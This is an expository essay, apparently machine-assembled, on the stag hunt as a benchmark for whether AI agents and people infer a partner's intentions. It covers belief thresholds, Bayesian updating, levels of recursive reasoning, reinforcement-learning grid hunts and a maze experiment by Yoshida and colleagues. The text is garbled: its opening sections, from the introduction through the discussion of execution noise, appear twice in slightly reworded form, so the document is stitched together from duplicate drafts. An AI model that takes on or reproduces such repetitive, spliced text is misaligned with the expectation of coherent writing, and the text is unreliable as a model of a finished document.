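# The stag hunt as a test of whether AI agents can infer and respond to others' intentions

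## The stag hunt and what a hunter has to believe

The stag hunt is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two or more players each choose between a large prize that takes a partner to win and a small prize that anyone can win alone. No player gains by cheating another. A player who was sure of the others would go for the large prize, but one who doubts them has good reason to settle for the small one, so the difficulty is predicting what the others will do. Researchers can therefore use the game to test whether an artificial agent, such as a language model or a program that learns by playing, can infer a partner's intentions and respond sensibly to them.

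The stag hunt takes its name from the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagines early humans hunting deer. Each man understood that he had to keep his post if the group was to catch the animal. But if a hare ran past within reach, he went after it and, once he had it, "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". Rousseau was writing about foresight. He imagined people who kept a commitment only as far as their immediate interests required and gave no thought to tomorrow.

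In modern versions, the hunter's difficulty is uncertainty about what the other will do, rather than appetite. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose track of each other, and each has to decide alone whether to carry on with the plan. Each prefers a shared deer to a hare of her own, but knows that the other may already have given up. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) points out that Rousseau left many details open, including what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays. Skyrms makes the simple assumptions that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else and that a lone hunter never gets a deer.

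### Two stable outcomes

Four numbers describe the game for two players. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | R | S |
| Player hunts hare | T | P |

The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward (R), temptation (T), punishment (P) and sucker's payoff (S). A stag hunt has R > T ≥ P > S. T can be slightly higher than P because a lone hare hunter has no competition for the hares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets looser conditions (R above both T and P, and P above S), which also cover hunts where two people catch hares more easily than one.

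A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from R to T. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from P to S. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. When one hunts stag and the other hare, either would do better by switching to match the other, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

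In the prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Skyrms gives them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. A player who defects (the counterpart of hunting hare) gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. In a single round, then, defecting is the best choice whatever the player believes the partner will do, and knowing the partner's intentions would not change it. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), stag hunters defect out of fear of an uncooperative partner, while players in the prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. In the table's notation, fear is P − S and greed is T − R, which is negative in a stag hunt.

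### The belief threshold

Suppose a player thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what a player gains by joining a partner who does turn up, times the chance of that happening. On the right is what a player loses by waiting for a partner who does not, again times its chance. Solving for p gives the belief threshold, the probability above which stag has the higher expected payoff:

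belief threshold = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which this section will call the 4-3-2-0 game, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. In the 5-4-3-0 game it is 3 / (1 + 3), or 3/4. In both games, a hunter gains one point by joining a willing partner. A hunter who hunts stag alone loses two points in the 4-3-2-0 game and three in the 5-4-3-0 game, so the 5-4-3-0 game requires more confidence that the partner will join.

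The economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993) use an even simpler two-player version in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. A joint stag pays 1, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and hare pays x whatever the partner does, so the threshold is x. They illustrate a high threshold with a bet in which a person wins $10,000 if somebody else accepts the same bet and loses $90,000 if the other person declines. Accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 per cent sure the other person will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

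The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the stable outcome that gives everyone the highest payoff, which in a stag hunt is everyone hunting stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer bet for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. When p is one half, hare has the higher expected payoff if T + P > R + S, which is equivalent to the belief threshold being above one half. Hare is risk-dominant in both the 4-3-2-0 game and the 5-4-3-0 game, so the two criteria favor different choices in these games.

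John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the idea of risk dominance in 1988, had an argument for why one half matters even though real players may have better information. In van Damme and Carlsson's version with payoff x, the argument starts with an outside observer who has no idea what a player believes and treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The player hunts stag if the belief is above x, so the observer forecasts stag with probability 1 − x. If each player adopts that forecast about the other, stag is the best response when 1 − x is greater than x, that is, when x is below one half.

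Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew, according to van Damme and Carlsson, that the ranking was hard to justify. Harsanyi abandoned this ranking in 1995. Laboratory results are also inconclusive. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which people frequently failed to coordinate on the better outcome, while Skyrms cites evidence that people will hunt stag even when it is risky.

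Hunting stag is riskier in a larger group if the hunt needs everyone. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4 for a successful stag hunt, 0 for a failed one and 3 for hunting hare regardless of what others do, so stag is the better choice on average only if the chance that everyone else turns up exceeds 75 per cent. A single partner must be at least that reliable, but nine partners who decide independently must each be about 97 per cent reliable. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

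### From a partner's move to a choice

Hare hunters must change their beliefs about one another to become stag hunters, and Skyrms complains that game theory as usually conceived doesn't explain how or why they would. The obvious candidate for an explanation is evidence, where a player sees what their partner does and changes their beliefs about the partner.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the movement. It weights each possible intention by how probable the observed move would be under that intention. Say a player starts out thinking it equally likely that the partner intends stag or hare (a prior of 0.5). The partner steps towards the stag. A partner who intends stag would make that move with probability 0.8. A partner who intends hare would make it with probability 0.3, perhaps because there is a hare in that direction too. The new belief, or posterior, is

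(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If the partner does what it intends, a player who infers a 0.73 probability that the partner intends to hunt stag should hunt stag in the 4-3-2-0 game, where the threshold is 2/3. The expected payoff is 2.91, against 2.73 for hare. In the 5-4-3-0 game the threshold is 3/4, so the player should still hunt hare, for an expected payoff of 3.73 against 3.64 for stag. The inference is the same in both games, but a researcher who saw only the choices might well conclude that the player in the 5-4-3-0 game had missed the signal.

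The prior matters as much as the step. A player with a prior of 0.6 would have ended at 0.8 and hunted stag in both games. So a single choice of hare could come from a player who misread the move, one who started out suspicious, or one who did the whole calculation correctly. To tell them apart, researchers need to either ask players directly about their belief or have them play several games with different thresholds.

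The loss from misreading a partner also depends on the payoffs. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) tests agents that infer intentions when moves sometimes differ from what the mover intended, so a hostile-looking act may be an accident. It concludes that such inference matters less in the stag hunt than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a stag hunt has no exploiter to guard against. That seems right for the game tested, but its payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1. With those payoffs, the threshold is exactly one half, and an agent loses one point by either standing alone at the post or deserting a willing partner. In the 5-4-3-0 game, an agent loses three times as much by trusting the wrong partner as by doubting the right one. I expect the value of reading a partner correctly to change with the payoffs, so a result from one payoff table is weak evidence about others.

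## The stag hunt and what a hunter has to believe

The stag hunt is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two or more players each choose between a large prize that takes a partner to win and a small prize that anyone can win alone. No player gains by cheating another. Players who are sure of the others will go for the large prize, but those with doubts have good reason to settle for the small one, so the hard part is predicting what the others will do. This makes the game useful for testing whether an artificial agent, such as a language model or a program that learns by playing, can infer a partner's intentions and respond sensibly.

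The name comes from a few lines of the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagines early humans hunting deer. Each man understood that he had to keep his post if the group was to catch the animal. But if a hare ran past within reach, he chased it and, once he had it, "worried very little about making his companions lose theirs". Rousseau was writing about a lack of foresight. These people kept a commitment only as far as their immediate interests required, and gave no thought to tomorrow.

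In modern versions of the stag hunt, the hunters' main difficulty is predicting what others will do, rather than resisting the temptation of a hare. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose track of each other, and each has to decide alone whether to carry on with the plan. Each prefers a shared deer to a hare of her own, but knows that the other may abandon her. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) points out that Rousseau left many details open, including what a hare is worth and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays. Skyrms assumes that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else and that a lone hunter never gets a deer.

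### Two stable outcomes

Four numbers describe the game for two players. The table gives the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | R | S |
| Player hunts hare | T | P |

The letters come from the prisoner's dilemma, where they stand for reward (R), temptation (T), punishment (P) and sucker's payoff (S). A stag hunt has R > T ≥ P > S. T can be a little above P because a lone hare hunter has no competition for the hares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* sets looser conditions (R above both T and P, and P above S), which also allow hunts where two people catch hares more easily than one.

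A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what a player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare lowers their payoff from R to T. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag lowers their payoff from P to S. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because either hunter would do better by switching to the other's choice.

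In the prisoner's dilemma T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Skyrms gives them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. A player who defects (the counterpart of hunting hare) gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the partner defects. In a single round, defecting is therefore the best choice whatever the player believes about the partner, and knowing the partner's intentions would not change it. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) distinguishes the two games by motive. Stag hunters defect out of fear of an uncooperative partner, while players in the prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. In the table's notation, fear is P − S and greed is T − R, which is negative in a stag hunt.

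### The belief threshold

Suppose a player thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is what a player gains by joining a partner who does turn up, times the chance of that happening. On the right is what a player loses by waiting for a partner who does not, again times its chance. Solving for p gives the belief threshold, the probability above which stag has the higher expected payoff:

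belief threshold = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the 4-3-2-0 game, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. In the 5-4-3-0 game it is 3 / (1 + 3), or 3/4. In both games, a hunter gains one point by joining a willing partner instead of hunting hare. Hunting stag alone loses the hunter two points in the first game and three in the second, so the second requires more confidence that the partner will hunt stag.

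In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993) use an even simpler two-player version. Hunting stag together yields 1 for each player, hunting stag alone yields 0, and hunting hare yields x whatever the partner does, so the threshold is x. They illustrate a high threshold with a bet in which a person wins $10,000 if somebody else accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that other person declines. Accepting makes sense only for someone more than 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

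Game theorists distinguish between payoff-dominant and risk-dominant equilibria. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the stable outcome that pays everyone most, which in a stag hunt is everyone hunting stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. With p at one half, hare has the higher expected payoff when T + P > R + S, which is equivalent to a belief threshold above one half. Hare is risk-dominant in both the 4-3-2-0 and 5-4-3-0 games.

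John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who set out the idea of risk dominance in a 1988 book, had an argument for why one half matters even though real players may have better information. In the version with payoff x, suppose an outside observer has no idea what a player believes and treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The player hunts stag if the belief is above x, so the observer forecasts stag with probability 1 − x. Now suppose each player adopts that forecast about the other. Stag is then the best response if 1 − x is greater than x, that is, if x is below one half.

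Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance. Van Damme and Carlsson note that the two knew this ranking was hard to justify, and Harsanyi gave it up in 1995. Laboratory results do not settle the matter either. Van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which people often failed to coordinate on the better outcome, while Skyrms cites evidence that people will hunt stag even when it is risky.

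If a hunt needs every hunter, hunting stag becomes riskier as the group grows. In Skyrms's example, a successful stag hunt pays 4, a failed one pays 0 and hare always pays 3, so stag is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else turns up exceeds 3/4. A single partner must therefore be 75 per cent reliable, but if there are nine partners who decide independently, each must be about 97 per cent reliable. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century when he wrote that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people could hardly do it.

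### From a partner's move to a choice

Hare hunters must change their beliefs about one another to become stag hunters, and Skyrms complains that game theory as usually conceived doesn't explain how or why they would. The obvious candidate is evidence. A player sees what their partner does and revises their belief about the partner.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the movement. It weights each possible intention by how probable the observed move would be under that intention. Say a player starts out thinking it equally likely that the partner intends stag or hare (a prior of 0.5). The partner steps towards the stag. A partner who intends stag would make that move with probability 0.8. A partner who intends hare would make it with probability 0.3, perhaps because there is a hare in that direction too. The new belief, or posterior, is

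(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If the partner will carry out whatever it intends, the player should hunt stag in the 4-3-2-0 game, because 0.73 is above the threshold of 2/3. The expected payoff is 2.91 for stag and 2.73 for hare. In the 5-4-3-0 game, 0.73 is below the threshold of 3/4, so the player should hunt hare, for an expected payoff of 3.73 against 3.64 for stag. The player's inference is the same in both games, but a researcher who saw only the choices might well conclude that the player in the 5-4-3-0 game had missed the signal.

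The choice also depends on the player's prior. A player who started at 0.6 would have ended at 0.8 and hunted stag in both games. So a single choice of hare could come from a player who misread the move, one who started out suspicious, or one who did the calculation correctly. Telling them apart requires more evidence, such as answers to a direct question about the belief or choices in several games with different thresholds.

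The harm from misreading a partner also depends on the payoffs. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) tests agents that infer intentions when players sometimes make moves they didn't intend, so that an apparent betrayal may be an accident. It concludes that inferring intentions matters less in the stag hunt than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a stag hunt has no exploiter to guard against. That seems right for the game tested, but its payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, which put the threshold at exactly one half. Either mistake (standing alone at the post, or deserting a willing partner) loses a single point. In the 5-4-3-0 game, trusting the wrong partner loses three times as many points as doubting the right one, so reading a partner correctly could well matter more there.

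### Beliefs about beliefs

The partner in the worked example had already decided what to do, and the player only had to work out what. More often the partner is still deciding. Call the hunters Ann and Ben. Ann should hunt stag if she thinks it likely enough that Ben will, but Ben will do so only if his own belief about Ann is above the threshold. So Ann needs a belief about Ben's belief, which depends in turn on what he thinks she believes about him, and nothing in the game ends this regress. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* states formally that when agents choose at the same moment, each has to guess the other's behaviour before there is anything definite to maximise.

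Reasoning further about each other's expectations does not help the hunters choose between stag and hare. If Ann expects Ben to hunt stag, thinks that he expects her to hunt stag, and so on, then stag is the right choice at every step, but the same is true of hare if they expect hare.

People often solve this problem by relying on what they already share. Hume's example was two men rowing a boat. Neither gets anywhere alone, and they fall into stroke without promising each other anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Hume thought each participant in a convention does his part because he believes the others will do theirs. The philosopher David Lewis built a much more detailed theory on that idea in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits him with the first explicit analysis of common knowledge, the condition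 in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Where stag hunting is the custom, hunters believe from past practice that the others will hunt stag, so they don't have to calculate it.

Skyrms extends the idea to the social contract. Life without a contract is the hare equilibrium, poor but free of risk, and life under one is the stag equilibrium. He also shows that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If there is always a 0.6 chance of another round, and players either defect every time or cooperate until the other defects, the expected total payoffs R, T, P and S are 7.5, 7, 5 and 4. This is a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 2/3. A player who expects the other to defect will still defect, so repetition doesn't remove the problem of trust.

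Two artificial agents that have never met may have no shared custom to rely on, so their designers have to stop the regress of beliefs about beliefs at some point. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common method, which gives each agent a level. (Theory of mind is the ability to represent another agent's goals, beliefs or intentions and to predict from them what it will do.) The level is the recursion depth, the number of steps of "I think that you think" that the agent carries out. A level-0 agent acts at random or follows a simple rule, and an agent at any higher level makes the best response to agents at lower levels.

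In a single round of the stag hunt, depth of reasoning has very little effect on what an agent hunts. A level-0 agent that picks at random hunts stag half the time. In the 4-3-2-0 game, one half is below the threshold for hunting stag, so level 1 hunts hare, and every higher level expects hare and hunts it too. If level 0 hunts stag instead, every level hunts stag. The assumption about level 0 therefore determines what the higher levels do, and a random level 0 leads to the risk-dominant outcome. This means that hunting stag is not evidence of deeper reasoning than hunting hare. Depth is easier to detect over a series of moves, and in *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) estimate it from people's choices in a sequential stag hunt.

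### From the table to a grid

When the stag hunt is written as a table, each player moves once, without seeing the others' moves. In many experiments with artificial agents, the hunters instead move around a grid with prey on some of the squares, and they can see each other's moves. Such a game is formally called a stochastic game. It consists of the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a reward for each agent. In a hunt, the state is the positions of all the hunters and prey.

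The rules in *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) are typical. Agents move up, down, left or right, or stay still. If enough of them stand on the stag's square at the same time, each gets a large reward, and if too few do, they get a penalty. Instead of hunting a hare, an agent can harvest a plant alone for a small reward. Small changes to such rules can affect how well a move indicates a player's intention. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) uses a five-by-five grid on which two players who reach the stag together get 5 each and a player who meets it alone loses 2. The stag in this version walks towards the nearest player at every step, so a player can end up beside it without meaning to, which makes being close to the stag poor evidence of intention.

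On a grid, evidence can also build up over several steps. If the partner in the worked example takes another step towards the stag, with the same probabilities, the belief rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and hunting stag becomes the better choice in the 5-4-3-0 game as well. A step the other way would have lowered the belief to 0.43. The hunters' problem would vanish if they took turns and each choice were final, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, whoever went first would hunt stag, knowing that the other would follow. A grid falls between that case and simultaneous choice, since the steps are visible but a partner two squares from the stag can still turn back for a hare.

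The worked example assumed the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. Researchers often derive such numbers from a noisy choice rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the payoff the agent expects from the action and β (beta) sets how reliably the agent chooses the higher-value action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes closer to always making its best response. Inverse planning uses this rule in reverse to infer, from an agent's moves, the goal that would make them sensible.

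The rule applies to the player's own choice as well. At a belief of 0.73 in the 4-3-2-0 game, the expected payoff from stag is only 0.18 points higher than from hare. An agent with exactly the right belief therefore hunts stag 55 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 86 per cent of the time with β = 10. Close to the threshold, a handful of choices is very weak evidence of what an agent has understood.

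Many agents in these worlds do not make this calculation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded, without being given a belief about its partner. The threshold still affects what it learns, because the partner's habits during training determine how often hunting stag is rewarded. In *AllenAct* (2020), a software framework for training agents, two learners hunted on a five-by-five map under different penalties for attacking the stag alone. They learned to take the stag together when the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2, but collected plants separately when it was 3. A larger penalty lowers S, which raises the belief threshold.

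The layout of the grid can have a similar effect. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ordinary learners that started near the hares on a four-by-four grid began hunting hare very early in training and never learned to cooperate. The learner's attitude to risk can also affect the outcome. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), hares were next to the starting points on a nine-by-nine grid and stags were in the corners. Agents with little aversion to risk settled on stag, and highly risk-averse agents settled on hare. None of these results requires a learner that represents its partner's intentions, so a trained agent may reliably hunt stag without inferring anything about its partner.

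### Watching and playing

Researchers test for such inference in two ways. In an observer task, the agent only watches others and reports or predicts what they will do. In an acting task, the agent is a player, and its payoff depends on its response. The stag hunt suits acting tasks. *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* explains that players have to infer from a partner's behaviour whether the partner is returning their cooperation, and change their own strategy if not. Affonso (2026) also uses acting tasks in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which has 25 language models play 38 games.

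One system can involve both tasks. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to watch a partner in the cooking game Overcooked and assign a probability to each intention on a list, such as picking up an onion. The game supplies the correct answers, so the researchers can score the network as an observer. The agent then uses the predictions to adapt its play to the partner, and the measure becomes how well the pair do together.

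An agent's prediction and action scores can differ. Many researchers call correct prediction "literal theory of mind" and well-adapted action "functional theory of mind". In the 5-4-3-0 game, an agent that reports 0.73 after the partner's step and then hunts hare has both predicted correctly and acted well. If it reports 0.73 but hunts stag, it has predicted correctly and chosen badly. An agent that always hunts stag would earn the full prize with a partner who does the same, even if it ignored all of the partner's moves. To detect such an agent, an experimenter has to vary the partner type (the fixed strategy a partner follows, which the agent does not know in advance) and include some partners who hunt hare.

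## People hunting with a computer partner in a maze

In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida and colleagues describe an experiment in which six volunteers hunted with two types of computer partner. One mostly went after rabbits, which replace hares in this version, and the other went after the stag. From the volunteers' moves, the researchers estimated that a recursion depth of five best described their play, which is deeper than most experiments on strategic thinking find. The interpretation of this number depends on the details of the game and the model used to estimate it.

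### The maze and the points

The maze was a grid with obstacles, one stag and two rabbits. The rabbits didn't move, and a hunter could catch one alone by walking onto its square, which earned 10 points. The stag moved and could always escape a single hunter. To catch it, both hunters had to stand next to it at the same time, which earned each of them 20 points. On every turn the stag moved first, then the volunteer, then the computer. Volunteers had two seconds to press a button for up, down, left or right, and stayed put if they were too slow.

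Each hunter started a round with 15 points and lost one every turn. A volunteer who caught a rabbit on turn 5 got 10 points for the rabbit and kept the 10 that remained, while the partner kept only its remaining 10. If the pair caught the stag on turn 8, each got 20 points and kept 7. The round ended at the first catch or at a time limit that varied at random around 15 turns. Only 4 of the 240 rounds ran out of time, since the stag was never more than nine moves from capture. The volunteers each played forty rounds in four blocks of ten, alternating between the two partners, and exchanged their points for money at the end.

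The rabbit-seeking partner, agent A, tried to catch a rabbit by itself unless both hunters were already close to the stag. The stag-seeking partner, agent B, chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Neither agent learned from the volunteer's actions.

If lost turns are ignored, R is 20, T and P are both 10, and S is 0. The belief threshold is then 10 / (10 + 10), or one half, so a volunteer should hunt stag whenever the partner is more likely than not to do the same. Because the threshold is exactly one half, neither outcome is risk-dominant, although Yoshida and colleagues call rabbit hunting risk-dominant in their general account of the game.

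The actual threshold varied from round to round. If a stag takes three turns longer to catch than a rabbit, R falls to 17 and the threshold rises to 10/17, or 0.59. The rule that the first catch ends the round lowers the threshold, because two rabbit hunters are in a race and the loser gets nothing. If each wins half the time, P is 5 instead of 10, and the threshold (without the time cost) is one third. With both adjustments it is 0.42. In the model the researchers fitted, a stag is worth 1 and a rabbit one half, whatever the other hunter is doing, so the threshold stays at one half.

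The paper also gives a general payoff table for the stag hunt, with the condition A > B ≥ C > D, which cannot be right. A is the payoff for hunting stag together, B for hunting rabbit while the partner hunts stag, C for hunting stag alone, and D for both hunting rabbit. If C is larger than D, a player does better hunting stag even when the partner hunts rabbit. Stag is then always the best choice, so the game has a single equilibrium and players don't need to infer each other's intentions. Swapping C and D gives A > B ≥ D > C, which has the two equilibria of a stag hunt and fits the experiment's payoffs of 20, 10, 10 and 0, in that order. The error looks like a labelling slip, and it doesn't affect the experiment.

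### Values of rising order

The model gives every position in the maze a value, which is the payoff available there plus the payoff a hunter can expect from the next move, the move after that, and so on:

v = ℓ + ℓP + ℓP² + …

Here ℓ lists the payoff at each position and P contains the probabilities of moving from one position to another. Hunters tend to move to neighbouring squares with higher values, following the noisy choice rule from the previous section with β set to 1. The values and the move probabilities depend on each other, so a computer starts with a rough guess and repeats the calculation until the two agree.

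Yoshida and colleagues first show the method with one hunter on a line of 16 squares, with a small prize on square 4 and a large one on square 12. After a few repetitions, the small prize still has the highest value, and a hunter following the values would get stuck there. After about 24 repetitions, a hunter following them would continue past the small prize to the large one. Since there is no partner yet, the improvement comes entirely from looking further ahead.

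With two hunters, each value belongs to a pair of positions, one for each hunter, so the line of 16 squares has 256 values per hunter. The stag on square 12 now gives a reward only when both hunters are on or near that square. To value a pair of positions, a hunter has to assume something about where the other will go next. The order of a value function indicates which assumption the hunter makes. A first-order hunter assumes that the other wanders with no goal. A second-order hunter assumes that the other is first-order, a third-order hunter assumes that the other is second-order, and so on.

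A first-order hunter usually goes for the rabbit. A partner who wanders at random is unlikely to be beside the stag at the right moment, so p is well below the threshold of one half. But if the partner is already next to the stag, it may still be there when the hunter arrives, so p is higher and the first-order hunter goes for the stag.

Higher-order reasoning builds on that exception. A second-order hunter knows that a first-order partner will come to the stag if it sees somebody waiting there, so the hunter can raise the chance of being joined by walking to the stag. A third-order hunter can count on a partner who reasons in that way. In the experiment's maze, the second-order values favour the stag when the partner is fairly close to it, and the highest-order values favour it even when the partner is far away. When the researchers simulated pairs of hunters on the line for 128 moves, low-order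 pairs ended up at the rabbit and high-order pairs at the stag.

Deeper reasoning about the partner had no such effect in the single-round 4-3-2-0 game, where a random level 0 led every higher level to hunt hare. Neither player could see the other's choice in that game, so going to the stag could not draw the partner along. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* reports a result similar to Yoshida and colleagues' from its own simulations, in which deeper reasoning promoted coordination when the stag hunt lasted several moves.

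A hunter's order affects its route as well as its choice of prey. If the partner is on the left of the stag, a first-order hunter takes the shortest route to the stag, while hunters of second order and above head for the stag's right side to trap it, which sometimes requires a detour. Such a detour is better evidence than the choice of stag that a player is taking the partner into account, because a player who simply preferred stags would have no reason to make it.

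### Reading the partner's order

The best response to a partner of order k is to play at order k + 1, so a player needs to work out k from the partner's moves. This again uses Bayes' rule, applied to the possible orders instead of the possible intentions.

Suppose a player thinks their partner is equally likely to be of order 1 or order 4. At a fork in the maze, a first-order partner would step towards the stag with probability 0.2 and a fourth-order partner with probability 0.6. If the partner takes that step, the player's belief in order 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second step with the same probabilities raises it to 0.9. A step that both orders would make equally often does not change the belief, so such steps can slow the inference considerably. In one simulation, both hunters started at the end of the line, with the rabbit and the stag in the same direction, and the partner's order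 took about sixty moves to become clear.

Players in the model repeat this calculation after every move. They then treat the most probable order as certain and play one order above it. In a game with two partner types and a threshold of one half, this shortcut doesn't change the player's choice, because the more probable type always has a probability above one half. But in the 5-4-3-0 game, a player who thought there was a 0.6 probability that the partner was a stag hunter would wrongly hunt stag, since the threshold is 0.75.

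Two players who both follow this procedure could keep raising each other's order forever, with one moving to order 3 because the other is at order 2, and the other then moving to order 4. Yoshida and colleagues prevent this with a cap, K. A player gives zero probability to any partner order above K, and so never plays above K + 1. Someone with a cap of 3 plays at order 4 at most, and treats a partner above order 3 as if they were at order 3 or lower. The experiment is meant to measure this cap, which describes how much sophistication a player can attribute to a partner. That is slightly different from how deeply the player is reasoning at a given moment.

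The researchers simulated two players with caps of 4 and 3 to check that they could recover a player's cap from moves alone. Both players started at order 1, and after about 20 moves each had identified how the other was playing. The researchers then compared fifty candidate models of the pair, half with fixed orders and half with players who updated. The correct model ranked first, with a probability of 94.5 per cent. The method therefore works if the true model is among the candidates, which is much easier to ensure in a simulation than with people.

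### Sixteen models of the same six people

Yoshida and colleagues compared sixteen models of the volunteers' moves. In eight of them, the player uses the same order, between 1 and 8, with both partners. In the other eight, the player infers the partner's order and responds to it, with a cap between 1 and 8. The models that infer the partner's order described the moves better than the fixed-order models, and the best had a cap of 5. The best fixed-order model had order 6. In the paper's example of a typical volunteer, the model places the player one order above each partner, at order 2 with agent A and order 6 with agent B.

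The estimate does not depend much on how noisy the researchers assumed people's choices to be. They had set β, the parameter that controls this noise, at 1. When they estimated it from the data, they got 1.6 for the group and between 1.5 and 1.8 for each individual. Changing β made little difference to the comparison between orders.

The comparison is good evidence that the volunteers adapted to their partner. A fixed model has to use one set of values with both agents, so it will do badly if people mostly chased rabbits with agent A and the stag with agent B. Yoshida and colleagues included the fixed models because players who value each other's payoffs can reach the same equilibrium behaviour without modelling anyone, but would not change strategy when the partner changed.

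It is much weaker evidence that the volunteers represented what their partner was thinking. *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) describes a simpler learner that only tracks how often the other player makes each choice. Suppose this learner initially puts the chance that its partner will hunt the stag at one half, as if it had already seen one stag hunt and one rabbit hunt. After three rounds in which the partner goes for the stag, its estimate is (1 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 0.8. After three rounds of rabbits, it is 0.2. By the fourth round of a ten-round block, the learner would choose the right prey with either agent, without any idea of the partner's goals or beliefs. None of the sixteen models is of this type. Yoshida and colleagues mention a related learner in their discussion, in connection with someone else's brain-imaging study, but they did not fit it to their own data.

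Attitudes to risk may also have affected the volunteers' choices. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* found that agents who distort probabilities, for instance by underestimating high ones when they see the game as a chance to gain, can coordinate on the stag more often than agents who maximise expected payoff. The model of the volunteers has no term for attitudes to risk. A fixed attitude could not explain a switch between partners, but it could affect how early somebody switched, and the model would have to treat that as a difference in depth or as noise.

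The figure of five is less certain than the finding that people adapted. One reason is that agent B, which follows a simple rule of chasing the stag even when a rabbit is near, came out at order 5 when the researchers fitted their model to its moves. Agent A came out at order 1. A partner with no beliefs about anyone can therefore score as high as somebody reasoning through five steps. A volunteer who had noticed that agent B always goes for the stag, and had decided to go along, could also score that high without such reasoning.

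Agent B also limits how high the estimate can go. No partner was above order 5, so nobody in the experiment had any reason to play above order 6. Yoshida and colleagues explain the result this way. The estimate for the same people might have been higher with a more sophisticated partner.

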